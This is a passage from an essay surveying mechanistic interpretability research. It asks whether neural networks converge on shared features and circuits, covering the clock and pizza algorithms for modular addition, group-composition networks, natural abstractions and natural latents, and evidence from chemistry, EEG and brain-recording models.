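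Components can also recur across tasks. Induction heads help a model with the sentence about John and Mary and with completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Successor heads raise the probability of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". According to *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026), they do this for weekdays, months, letters and numbers in several model families. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes 28 neurons that Llama-3.1-8B uses both for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month is six months after August. Such reuse is a reason to expect the model to handle new examples correctly, as long as it uses the same neurons for them.

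How much reuse researchers find may depend on how they look for it. *Artificial Unintelligence?* identified a separate circuit for each of several tasks of this kind, and the circuits shared few neurons.

### Transformers and Mamba

Comparing networks with different designs is a more demanding test. An attention head can draw directly on any earlier token, while Mamba, an alternative design, keeps a running summary of the text and updates it at every token. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared Pythia-160M with a Mamba model of similar size.

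On average, a sparse autoencoder feature in Pythia had a correlation of 0.74 with its best match in Mamba. The figure was 0.76 for a second Pythia model with a different random seed, and 0.81 for a second autoencoder trained on the same Pythia model. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the correlation only slightly more than changing the seed did. The closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, and more complex features tended to match less closely.

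Wang and colleagues also found a circuit in Mamba that continues repeated sequences and has a structure analogous to the one in transformers. But Mamba often adds a token's information to its running summary only when it processes the next token, which it can do because another component mixes each token with the few before it. Someone who expected Mamba to store the information at the token itself would look in the wrong place.

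This is good evidence that the same circuit can form in different architectures. But both models were small, tokenized text the same way and learned from the same human text, so the comparison can't show whether the circuit would also form with different data.

### Clock and pizza

Small networks trained on arithmetic are the clearest counterexamples, because researchers can work out nearly everything the network does. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They found that it places the numbers on circles and adds their angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees. Their sum, 420 degrees, is the same as 60 degrees, the position of 2.

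The network used five circles, each with the numbers in a different order. Removing all the other periodic patterns slightly improved its performance, which is strong evidence that it relied on these circles to compute its answers.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that a slightly different network also places the numbers on circles but adds them by another method. It averages the positions of the two numbers to get their midpoint. For 9 and 5, the midpoint lies halfway from the centre to 7. All pairs that add up to 2 have their midpoints on the line that runs from 1 through the centre to 7, and every other sum has its own line. To find the sum, the network therefore only has to determine which line the midpoint is on. The method is called "pizza" because the lines divide the circle into slices.

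| Sum | Position of the midpoint | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9 + 5 | Halfway from the centre to 7 | 2 |
| 11 + 3 | Halfway from the centre to 1 | 2 |
| 10 + 4 | At the centre | Unclear |
| 9 + 3 | At the centre | Unclear |

The last two rows show the method's weakness. Numbers on opposite sides of the circle always have their midpoint at the centre, which lies on every line. The same weakness appears in the score that each method gives to a possible answer *c*:

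clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Here *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers, which is 30 degrees on a 12-hour clock. Both scores are highest for the correct answer, but the pizza score has an extra factor that depends on how far apart *a* and *b* are. This factor is 0.5 for 9 + 5 and zero for 10 + 4, so every answer to 10 + 4 gets the same pizza score.

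The networks that Zhong and colleagues studied did addition that wraps around at 59. Since 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, but the pizza network still had difficulty with nearly opposite pairs. It compensated by combining several circles, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another. When the team restricted it to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, the pizza network reached 91.4% and the clock network reached 100%.

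The two networks differed only in their attention. The clock method must multiply values from the two numbers, which attention can do. The pizza method needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention from zero, where every token always gets the same weight, up to the normal level. Networks with weak attention mostly learned the pizza method, while those with strong attention mostly learned the clock method. In wider networks, attention had to be stronger for the clock method to become the more common one.

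Many networks learned neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers met the team's strict criterion for placing numbers on circles. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the team left a detailed analysis of them for later.

### Two algorithms or two versions of one

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later disputed that clock and pizza networks differ, in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They re-examined both kinds of network, including two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. They grouped the neurons that use the same circle and studied each group as a whole. In both kinds of network, the first layer of neurons received the sum of the two positions, as in the pizza method, and responded most when the two numbers were close together. Across hundreds of newly trained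 networks, the two designs were almost indistinguishable by this test. The team concludes that the clock method is possible but does not arise naturally.

One other design, which receives the two numbers side by side instead of added together, did behave differently. Its first layer keeps both angles separate. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count this design as part of the same family, because adding the two positions gives the pizza version.

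*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports results that seem to favour the clock. The study trained networks on modular addition with several learning rules and evaluated them with a score from Zhong and colleagues. The score is near 1 when a network's confidence in the right answer doesn't depend on the difference between the two numbers. Zhong and colleagues measured 0.85 for their clock network and 0.17 for their pizza network, while all the new networks scored between 0.976 and 0.990. However, a high score doesn't prove that a network uses the clock method internally, because the score only describes outputs, and the outputs of a network that keeps the two angles separate also depend little on their difference.

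McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe all these networks at a more abstract level, comparing their method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 9 + 5 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by either 3 or 4, and 2 is the only number from 0 to 11 that does the same. Each circle in the networks similarly, but only roughly, narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and several circles together identify the right one. The number of circles grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible answers. On this account, clock and pizza are two ways of carrying out the same algorithm.

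Whether these networks share a circuit therefore depends partly on how detailed the description is. With the abstract description, someone examining a new network would know to look for circles and for the way their results combine. But they could not use it to predict that a pizza network restricted to one circle fails on nearly opposite numbers. Predicting errors on unusual inputs requires the more detailed description, and networks are less alike at that level.

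### Combining rearrangements

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements in which any two combine into a third. The 120 rearrangements of five objects form another, since doing two in a row has the same effect as doing a single rearrangement. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to combine the elements of seven groups, including this one.

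They concluded that all the networks used a generalised version of the clock method. It replaces each element by a matrix, a square table of numbers, in such a way that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two elements. On a clock, the matrices are rotations. Most groups allow several such codes, and mathematicians have a complete list of the basic ones for each finite group. The simplest code for rearrangements replaces each one by +1 or −1, depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps. With any of these codes, the network would work as follows:

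1. Look up the matrices for the elements *a* and *b*.
2. Multiply them to get the matrix of the combined element.
3. For each possible answer *c*, multiply the result by the inverse of *c*'s matrix and add up the numbers on the diagonal. The total is highest when *c* is correct.

Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks, differing only in their random seeds, on rearrangements of five objects. Most commonly a network used two codes, typically the +1/−1 code and one with 4-by-4 matrices. Others used different codes or more of them. The team calls this evidence for *weak universality*, in which networks share general principles, and against *strong universality*, in which they learn the same features and circuits.

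Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and reached a different conclusion about what the networks compute. Except for the +1/−1 code, they found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices. In their account, many neurons test simple facts, such as whether a particular object ends up in a particular place. Each of the two inputs contributes a number to such a neuron, and the numbers cancel if and only if the fact is true. For five objects, 25 such tests are enough to identify any rearrangement.

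The neurons in these networks output zero whenever their input is negative, so they detect cancellation imperfectly. Stander and colleagues replaced this rule with the absolute value, which is zero only when the two numbers cancel. The networks' error fell even though they had trained with the original rule. The matrix account doesn't predict this, and most of the evidence for it also fits Stander and colleagues' account.

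In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argue that both accounts describe individual neurons correctly but don't fully explain how the neurons work together. They proposed a combined account and tested it by turning it into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. If an explanation leaves out something important, the program can't guarantee much. Across 100 networks trained on rearrangements of five objects, the new account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 and almost nothing for about half. The account by Stander and colleagues gave no useful guarantee for any network. Wu and colleagues caution that a failed guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation, since their program may have set the minimum too low.

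They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not work as that account describes, and the results pointed in the same direction as the original results. An explanation can therefore pass several sensible tests and still be wrong. The same problem could affect claims about shared circuits in language models, where researchers can't check every input as they can here. Two models might seem to share a circuit only because researchers described both in the same incomplete way.

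### Attention design and concentrated circuits

Circuits also differ in how many components they involve, which affects how hard they are to study. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models on three tasks: finding the right name in sentences like the one about John and Mary, continuing repeated sequences, and recalling facts such as the capital of France. The study disabled attention heads one after another, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to destroy 80% of the performance:

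| Model | Names | Repeated sequences | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | No working circuit | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

For facts in the smallest Qwen model, the study's text gives eight instead of one. Either way, the families differ from each other much more than sizes within a family do. Pythia's most important heads for facts also changed between easier and harder questions, while Qwen's stayed the same.

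Venkatesh attributes this to the design of the attention heads. Each head in Pythia separately computes what information it copies from earlier tokens, while groups of heads in Qwen share this part of the computation, which saves memory. Many leading models use a design similar to Qwen's, so their circuits may be easier to locate than their size suggests.

The study doesn't establish that the attention design is the cause, because Pythia and Qwen also differ in training data and methods. Venkatesh acknowledges that settling the question would require matched models trained with and without sharing. The counts may also exaggerate the difference, because disabling a shared part affects several heads at once (six or seven in the two larger Qwen models), so each removal does more damage in Qwen than in Pythia.

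A small count also doesn't mean that a single head contains the whole circuit. In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head for both names and facts was in the first layer. It may prepare the input in a way that many tasks depend on, so removing it would break those tasks without showing how the model performs them. The results seem to conflict with those of Tigges and colleagues, who found larger circuits in larger models. This may be because they counted the connections needed to perform a task, while Venkatesh counted the removals needed to break it.

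### Which solution a network learns

Separately trained networks in these studies often draw on a common set of solutions, and less often all learn the same one. Induction heads come closest to a single solution that recurs across seeds, sizes and even architectures, perhaps because there are few simple ways to continue a repeated sequence. When a task has several good solutions, the one a network learns depends more on its design and on chance.

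Researchers can partly predict which solution a network will learn. In modular addition, the strength of attention and the width of the network seem to matter. For rearrangements, networks learn one code with 4-by-4 matrices more often than another code of the same size. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the number of neurons a complete circuit needs, which is at least 25 for the first code and 100 for the second. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) proves that a simplified network learns the codes one at a time, in an order that depends on how the inputs are encoded. Chance also plays a part. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) analyses an idealised training process in which a neuron is equally likely to settle on any of the available codes, apart from a trivial one that treats all elements alike.

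A known repertoire could serve as the periodic table that Olah and colleagues hoped for. This works best for groups, where mathematics provides the full list of codes. Even there, about half of the networks didn't fit the best account closely enough for a guarantee. Nobody has a list of the possible solutions for planning or deception in a language model, and a more capable model might use one that weaker models couldn't learn.

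## Why networks agree: the structure of the world or shared human data

Whether stronger models will keep using familiar features and circuits depends on why today's networks share them. Premise 4 of the optimistic argument is that the cause of this sharing will still act on more capable models. The premise is most likely to hold if the structure of the world favours certain concepts, because it will favour them no matter who builds the next model. It is much less certain if networks share features because they were trained on shared human data.

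### The case that the world fixes the concepts

A mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but not the position of each hair, because the effect of a single hair is lost in noise before it reaches the mouse. A robot watching the same cat would have the same reason to track its position and ignore its hairs. The natural abstraction hypothesis generalises from cases like this, holding that the structure of the world tends to lead different observers to the same summaries, called *natural abstractions*.

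The natural abstraction hypothesis comes from John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher. In the version that *Natural Abstraction* quotes, the information about a system that is relevant far away from it is usually much smaller than a full description of the system. It also holds that these summaries are the concepts people use, and that a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same ones. In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he said that abstraction depends mostly on how the world is structured, not on how a mind is organised.

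In *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, a set of Topos Institute slides, Wentworth argues that science could not work as it does unless small summaries were usually enough. If every experiment depended on the detailed state of distant objects, nobody could repeat one. He also cites small children, who learn new words from a handful of examples. These are too few to pick out the right meaning from all possible ones, so the child must already have divided the world into likely candidates.

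In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) separate several claims that discussions of the hypothesis often run together. One of their examples is a rotating gear:

| Claim | What it means for the gear |
|---|---|
| The universe allows good summaries | A few numbers, such as speed, predict most of its effects on other things |
| Most learners draw on the same small stock of summaries | Some track its speed and others its temperature, but none tracks the motion of one particular atom |
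| The stock is roughly discrete | Learners use speed and temperature, not arbitrary blends of the two |
| General-purpose learners can acquire any summary in the stock | Someone who has never needed the concept of temperature can still learn it |
| People and machine learning models both use the stock | A network that learned about gears would also track things like speed |

They separate these from a mathematical claim that natural abstractions depend only on *redundant* information, which can be recovered from many different parts of a system. For example, any small patch of a gear is enough to work out how fast the whole gear is turning, but not the velocity of a single atom far from that patch. On this account, most information is not redundant because physical influences pass through many intermediate steps, and noise destroys most details along the way.

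The evidence for convergence supports only some of the claims in the table. Similar representations in today's networks fit the idea of a common stock, and the features people recognise in them suggest that people use it too. The hope that stronger models will stay readable also depends on the claim about general-purpose learners, because a stronger model may use summaries that people have not needed so far. Discreteness also matters, because if learners could use any blend of speed and temperature, two networks might contain the same information without sharing any features.

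### Natural latents

Two models can make identical predictions while using very different concepts, a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one observer's concept must be recoverable from another observer's model. They study *latents*, quantities that a model uses to explain its observations but doesn't observe directly.

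Suppose a coin comes from one of two machines. Coins from one machine land heads 90% of the time, and coins from the other 10%. Alice and Bob see 100 flips of the coin, *X*₁, and then another 100, *X*₂. Alice explains the flips by the machine the coin came from, Λ. Her latent meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) *P*(*X*₂ | Λ). Once Alice knows the machine, the first batch of flips gives her no further help in predicting the second.
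- *Redundancy*: *H*(Λ | *X*₁) ≈ 0 and *H*(Λ | *X*₂) ≈ 0, where *H* is the uncertainty that remains, in bits. Either batch alone is enough to identify the machine almost with certainty.

A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. Wentworth and Lorell's main physical example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a container. Any sizeable portion of the gas reveals the temperature, and once someone knows it, the detailed state of one portion gives almost no information about a distant one.

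Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, any latent that Bob could use to fully explain the connection between the batches determines hers. Bob may think in terms that Alice finds bizarre, and his latent may contain much more than hers, but it must specify which machine the coin came from. Otherwise, the first batch would still reveal the machine and so help predict the second, even for someone who knew Bob's latent. His latent would then not fully explain the connection.

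They also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use the second batch itself as his latent, because someone who knows it has nothing left to predict. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must then be recoverable from the second batch alone, and by the same reasoning from the first alone. If she had included the exact number of heads in the first batch, Bob might not be able to recover it.

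The result also holds approximately. In a worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. Knowing one batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the more common side in the other, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias then leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the more common side.

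If Alice is a person and Bob is a network, this means that the network's variables must contain the person's natural concepts, however strange those variables are. But the guarantee requires that both make the same predictions about the two observations, that they divide the world into the same two parts, and that the network's variables fully explain how the observations are related. A natural latent must also exist, and often none does. For example, the heights of two brothers are related, but neither height precisely reveals any shared cause.

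The requirement of equal predictions is strict, because small differences in prediction can produce very different natural latents. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, Wentworth and Lorell consider a cable that carries a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, while Bob is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about one in a quadrillion, so by a standard measure their predictions are only about 50 bits apart. Yet Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit message and Bob's is empty. Wentworth and Lorell found a way to construct latents that limits such differences, but they call the limit mediocre.

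The theorem also doesn't show that learners will use natural latents, but Wentworth and Lorell offer an intuitive argument that they will. A natural latent is the smallest summary that fully explains the connection between two observations, so a system with limited capacity that must predict one from the other has a reason to use it.

### Disputes about the theory

Chan, Lang and Jenner find the hypothesis partly plausible, but argue that the mathematics supports it less than readers might think. Their most important objection for interpretability is that information theory ignores how information is encoded. An encrypted message contains the same information as the original, but nobody without the key can read it. A network's variables could likewise determine a human concept, but only through a calculation that no one can carry out. For models to be readable, human concepts must be easy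 to recover from them, and the theorems don't address this.

They also object that what counts as redundant depends on how one describes the system. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. If the description lists their two positions, either position reveals the side, so that information is redundant. But physicists could equally describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. Then only the centre of mass reveals the side, so the information is no longer redundant.

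Wentworth accepted the point about encoding but not the one about descriptions. He answered that things mostly interact with what is near them, which gives the universe a strongly preferred division into local parts, and that a description mixing distant parts would be unnatural for any observer inside the world. The critics replied that the centre of mass seems a reasonable quantity even for particles that are far apart. Nobody has yet given a general rule for choosing the right variables.

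Some of the earlier theorems applied only in the limit of infinite distance, but useful concepts work at moderate distances. A gear's speed, for example, matters to someone standing beside it but not to anyone in another galaxy. The 2025 theorem largely avoids this problem because it covers two observations at any distance and tolerates small errors, but other gaps remain. Chan, Lang and Jenner found no theorem showing that training or evolution leads learners to the same abstractions, and none showing that the abstractions are discrete. They also noted in 2023 that Wentworth had published no major experiments almost two years after announcing a plan to test the hypothesis. They thought researchers who look inside networks were already making more progress on the question.

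*Abstractions are not Natural* is more sceptical and attributes shared concepts almost entirely to similarities between the learners. A system with a black-and-white camera would not form the concept of blue, however long it watched the world. Learners with different goals can also form different concepts, even if their world, their view of it and their limits are identical. For example, two programs might play a game on a grid of 36 black and white pixels, and both have to be short. One earns points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, so it will probably use the categories "top half" and "bottom half". The other earns points for a black centre with a white border, so it will probably use "centre" and "border" instead.

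The essay argues that the hypothesis comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical concepts if it only covers learners with similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals. Replying in the comments, Wentworth accepts only one of these restrictions, that the learners must live in mostly the same environment. Different senses make convergence harder but not impossible. People can't see infrared or radio waves, for example, but they developed concepts for both once they had the means to study them. Different goals shouldn't matter if they require general-purpose abilities and the system has acquired those abilities. A system could avoid natural abstractions by simulating every particle, but this would take an enormous amount of computation.

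Wentworth also says it would count against the hypothesis if generally capable systems with different goals or under different pressures failed to converge. The hypothesis is therefore testable in principle, but today's networks can't test it well. A defender can say that two networks disagree because they aren't capable enough yet, and networks that agree may have been similar from the start.

Another comment on the essay blurs the distinction between the world and human concepts. If both programs played on the same grid, each would have to learn the other's categories to predict its moves. People are likewise part of the world AI systems operate in. A system that had to predict them would have a reason to learn what they mean by a promise or a public holiday, even if nothing else in the world favoured those concepts.

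### Shared human data as the cause

The rival explanation is that networks agree because people select or produce almost all of the networks' training data. People influence how subjects are represented as well as which subjects appear. They usually photograph a dog from a few metres away, with a camera designed to capture the colours that human eyes distinguish, and describe it with a word their language already has.

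Language models have even more in common. Rival companies train them on much of the same web text, including many of the same encyclopedia articles, news stories and forum posts. Most are transformers, as are many vision models, and nearly all learn by repeated small changes to their weights. Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence: many tasks, large capacity and a bias towards simple solutions. All three act on all of these models, but the tasks come from human data, and the bias depends partly on training methods that people chose.

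Developers also sometimes train one model on the outputs of another, which is called *distillation*. For example, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a version of Meta's Llama on answers from its own model R1. If the two models now represent something alike, this may only show that the training worked. Developers can also train models on other models' outputs unintentionally, because AI systems produce a growing share of web text and later models learn from it.

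The shared-data explanation fits Koepke and colleagues' finding that language models agree much more closely with one another than with vision models, because only the language models share training text. But captions leave out detail that images contain, which could produce the same pattern even if the structure of the world determined which concepts networks learn.

Both explanations can be partly true. Suppose networks learned the concept of a dog from human data, and people have the concept because dogs are a distinct group of animals. A capable network without human data would probably form it anyway. But that network would have no reason to form a concept of public holidays, which exist only because people agreed on them. Premise 4 could therefore be true of some concepts and false of others, so it matters which ones a safety argument relies on.

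### How many witnesses the models are

Convergence by itself does little to decide between the two explanations, because both predict it. Some illustrative numbers show how little. Suppose that convergence has a probability of 0.9 if the world is the main cause and 0.8 if shared human data are, and that someone initially considers the two equally likely. After seeing that networks converge, this person should give the world explanation a probability of

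(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53

The observation has moved them from 50% to only about 53%.

Many agreeing models might seem to add up to strong evidence even so. With the same invented numbers, each independent observation of convergence would multiply the odds by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125:

| Independent observations | Probability that the world is the main cause |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53% |
| 5 | 64% |
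| 10 | 76% |
| 20 | 91% |

But twenty newspapers that print the same agency report provide only one account of the event. Similarly, if twenty models learned from the same web text, their agreement may count as little more than one observation, and the probability should stay near 53%.

How many independent observations a group of models provides depends on the question. If fifty networks differ only in their random starting weights, their agreement is good evidence that it doesn't depend on those weights. But they all share the same training data, so they count as only one observation when the question is whether their agreement depends on that data.

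Researchers can learn much more from an observation that is far more likely under one explanation than the other. Suppose two networks with no human data in common would have a 0.8 probability of converging if the world is the main cause, but only 0.2 if shared data are. Seeing them converge would then raise the probability of the world explanation from 50% to 80%. No experiment so far has removed human selection completely, but some have reduced it.

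### Molecules, materials and proteins

Scientific data contain much less human description than photographs and captions do. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models, most of them built for chemistry, materials science or biology. Some read strings of letters that describe which atoms in a molecule are connected, some take the positions of the atoms in space, and others take the sequence or structure of a protein. A few were general language models. The team gave the models the same molecules, materials or proteins and compared the resulting representations, mainly with a version of CKA that uses only near neighbours.

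Models that take strings and models that take atomic positions agreed more than the best pairs of vision and language models had in the 2024 experiment. This is partly because the molecules in this test were small and close to their most stable shapes, so the connections between atoms nearly determine their positions. Protein models that take sequences and those that take structures agreed almost twice as well as the best such pairs for small molecules. This fits the world explanation, since a protein's sequence largely determines how it folds. However, the comparison includes two models, ESM3 and ProstT5, that accept both kinds of input, and one would expect such a model to represent a protein similarly from either kind.

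Edamadaka and colleagues also found support for premise 2. Materials models that predicted energies more accurately were more similar to the best model, Meta's UMA. But UMA and many of the other models had trained on OMat24, the dataset the team used for this test. Training on it would make a model both more accurate on the test and more similar to UMA, so shared data could explain part of the trend. MACE-OFF, a model for small molecules, predicted energies well but had little similarity to the other strong models. The team suspects that its solution works only for a narrow range of molecules, because it did worse than another model on a more varied test.

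The models also agreed on unfamiliar inputs, but because they failed in similar ways. Most of the materials models had not been trained on anything like the large molecules in the OMol25 dataset. Nearly all of them predicted these molecules' energies poorly, yet their representations contained almost the same information, and each lacked features needed to describe the molecules properly. High similarity can therefore mean that models are missing the same features, and a stronger model that learned them would become less like the others.

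Human choices still shape these data considerably. Chemists and materials scientists decided which substances to include, and three of the models that read strings learned from the same public database, PubChem. The energies come mostly from computer simulations that use approximations, so models could agree because they learned the same errors. Protein sequences are the least human data in the comparison because evolution produced them, but the known structures are mostly those that laboratories were able to determine and considered worth the effort.

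Designers also build some physics into the models. A molecule's energy doesn't change when the molecule rotates, and some designs guarantee that the model's predictions follow this rule. One version of the Orb model has no such guarantee, but its developers added a training penalty that encourages it to follow the rule. This version agreed closely with the designs that guarantee the rule, while a version without the penalty agreed only weakly. Although the rule is a fact about the world, the close agreement appeared only when developers built the rule into the training.

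### Changing the data but not the design

A more direct test keeps a network's design fixed and changes its training data. The materials models allow this comparison because developers have trained the same designs on different datasets. Edamadaka and colleagues found that on familiar materials, the dataset affected how similar models were more than the design did. An eSEN model trained on OMat24 was more similar to a model of another design trained on OMat24 than to an eSEN model trained on a different dataset. On unfamiliar molecules, by contrast, models with the same design were the most similar.

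This result counts against a strong version of the world explanation. Both collections describe materials that obey the same physics, so if the world had already determined the representations, changing the collection should have mattered less. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that today's materials models are limited by their data and would need much more varied training to reach a general representation. If they are right, the convergence that the world explanation predicts mostly hasn't happened yet in these models.

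Experiments outside chemistry also suggest that shared data contribute more to the agreement than shared designs do. Kornblith and colleagues found that changing the dataset made the later layers of image networks dissimilar. Wang and colleagues found that changing the design from a transformer to Mamba hardly affected how well features matched. However, the studies used different measures, so their results aren't directly comparable.

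People chose what went into all of these datasets, so swapping one for another shows only that the choice matters. A better test would train one network on ordinary photographs and text, and another on recordings that nobody had selected, such as those from sensors left running in random places. People would still have designed the sensors, but they wouldn't have decided what was worth recording. If the two networks still formed the same concepts, this would be much better evidence for the world explanation than agreement between another pair of models trained on web data.

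### Recordings of brain activity

Unlike text, recordings of brain activity are not made to communicate. *The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models from five families, all trained on electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp. The families differ in design, training data and training goal. The study used recordings of six people who had watched the same three hours of the television series *The Big Bang Theory*.

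Each model's quality was measured by how well standard properties of the EEG signal, such as its strength in different frequency bands, could be read from the model's representation. Better models were more similar to models from other families, by both neighbour overlap and CKA. The number of parameters did not consistently predict similarity.

Consecutive moments of a recording resemble each other, as do consecutive moments of a television episode, and this makes unrelated models seem to agree. The team also had to correct for this, so they estimated chance agreement by shifting one recording in time against the other. Randomly shuffling the moments would have removed the resemblance between consecutive moments and made the chance level look too low. All 78 pairs of EEG models exceeded the chance level for neighbour overlap, and 75 did for CKA.

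Better EEG models also had higher CKA with language models given descriptions of the scenes. The relation was weaker and less consistent for vision models, and neighbour overlap showed no consistent trend with either language or vision models. Gröger and colleagues had found the opposite when comparing vision models with language models, where calibration weakened the trend in CKA but not in neighbour overlap. Waehner and colleagues suggest that fine details of an EEG signal reflect simple sights and sounds, while its overall structure may reflect meaning, but they did not test this.

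The agreement among EEG models shows that convergence doesn't depend on captions or other human descriptions. But people still chose where to place the electrodes, how to process the signal and which programme to show, and the recordings come from human brains. The quality measure may also produce part of the trend, because two models that both encode the same short list of signal properties well will be similar in those respects. The result comes from only 14 models, six viewers and one television series, so it needs repeating.

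A larger body of research compares language models directly with the brain. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 studies that used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain. In most of them, people read, listened or watched in a scanner while a model processed the same material. Researchers then fitted a linear map to predict the recorded brain activity from the model's representation, and measured how good the predictions were. The reviewers conclude that the evidence supports convergence between brains and models, and that larger and better models generally match brain activity more closely.

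Some of the studies they describe weaken this conclusion. Larger models have longer vectors, which give the linear map more numbers to work with even if the model has learned nothing. When Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design and size, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. In an earlier study of GPT-2, Hosseini and colleagues found that a model trained on 100 million words, roughly a child's experience of language, matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions. Further improvement in predicting text did not increase the match. If this holds generally, gains in capability bring models closer to the brain only early on.

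Brains and transformers have very different designs, so agreement between them is some evidence that design alone doesn't explain convergence. It is much weaker evidence about whether convergence comes from the structure of the world or from shared human data, because this comparison involves more human selection than any other. People wrote the text that the models learned from and made the stories and films that volunteers followed in the scanner. If human brains shaped the training data, both explanations predict that the models will resemble human brains.

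Other animals offer a cleaner comparison, since they don't learn from human text or photographs. In a survey that Chan, Lang and Jenner quote, the neuroscientist Jan Kirchner lists fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques among the animals with neurons that respond to lines at particular angles. Artificial networks learn similar detectors, which is hard to explain without the structure of the world. But according to the survey, only some species arrange these neurons in a pinwheel pattern in the visual part of the brain. Line detectors are also among the simplest visual features, so they are weak evidence that the structure of the world also leads networks to share concepts such as honesty or danger.

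### Natural concepts that people lack

If future tests favour the world explanation and capable learners do converge on natural abstractions, Premise 4 would be true of the similarity between networks. But the networks might still share concepts that people lack. Chan, Lang and Jenner note that the hypothesis doesn't imply that people use every natural abstraction. Infrared light is one of Wentworth's own examples of a useful concept, and for most of history nobody had that concept.

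The theorem about natural latents doesn't close this gap. If a person takes Alice's place and a stronger model takes Bob's, the theorem guarantees that the model's variables determine the person's natural concepts. It doesn't guarantee that the person can reconstruct the model's other variables. It also assumes that both make the same predictions, so the guarantee is least secure where the model knows more than people do and will often predict better.

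Under the hypothesis, the gap could close in a different way, because general-purpose learners can acquire any natural abstraction once they need it. People learned about infrared light, and on this view they could learn a stronger model's concepts too. Chan, Lang and Jenner add the important condition that the concept must not be too complex for a human brain. A highly redundant concept can still be too complex. For example, nearly every cell of every oak contains much the same DNA sequence, but the sequence is hundreds of millions of letters long, and no one could keep it in mind.

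## Shared concepts and readable concepts: what scale does to readability

Premise 3 of the optimistic argument is that people can read what capable networks share. Convergence doesn't guarantee this, because two networks can represent every input the same way and both be unreadable. To find out whether larger models become easier or harder to read, researchers have to test how well people and their tools understand models of different sizes.

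### Why similarity scores cannot measure readability

Suppose network A has one neuron for cats and one for cars. Network B has the same representations, rotated by 45 degrees:

| Photograph | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Car | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Cat and car | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

Every inner product is the same in both networks, so their CKA score is perfect. But only network A has neurons with a single meaning. In network B, the second neuron responds equally to cats and cars, and the first is at zero when a photograph shows both or neither. The two networks can still give identical answers if network B's next layer first reverses the rotation.

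A researcher who looks for directions instead of neurons can still read network B. The inner product of its activations with the direction (0.71, 0.71) is 1 for both photographs that contain a cat and 0 for the one that doesn't. The rotation therefore breaks the method that reads neurons but not the one that reads directions, and CKA doesn't measure whether either method works.

A better tool would not help if the concept were unfamiliar. Two weather models might both have a direction for some property of the atmosphere that no meteorologist has thought of. Their kernels would match just as well as if the direction stood for rain, but the match would not help anyone read either model.

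### How a feature can fail to be readable

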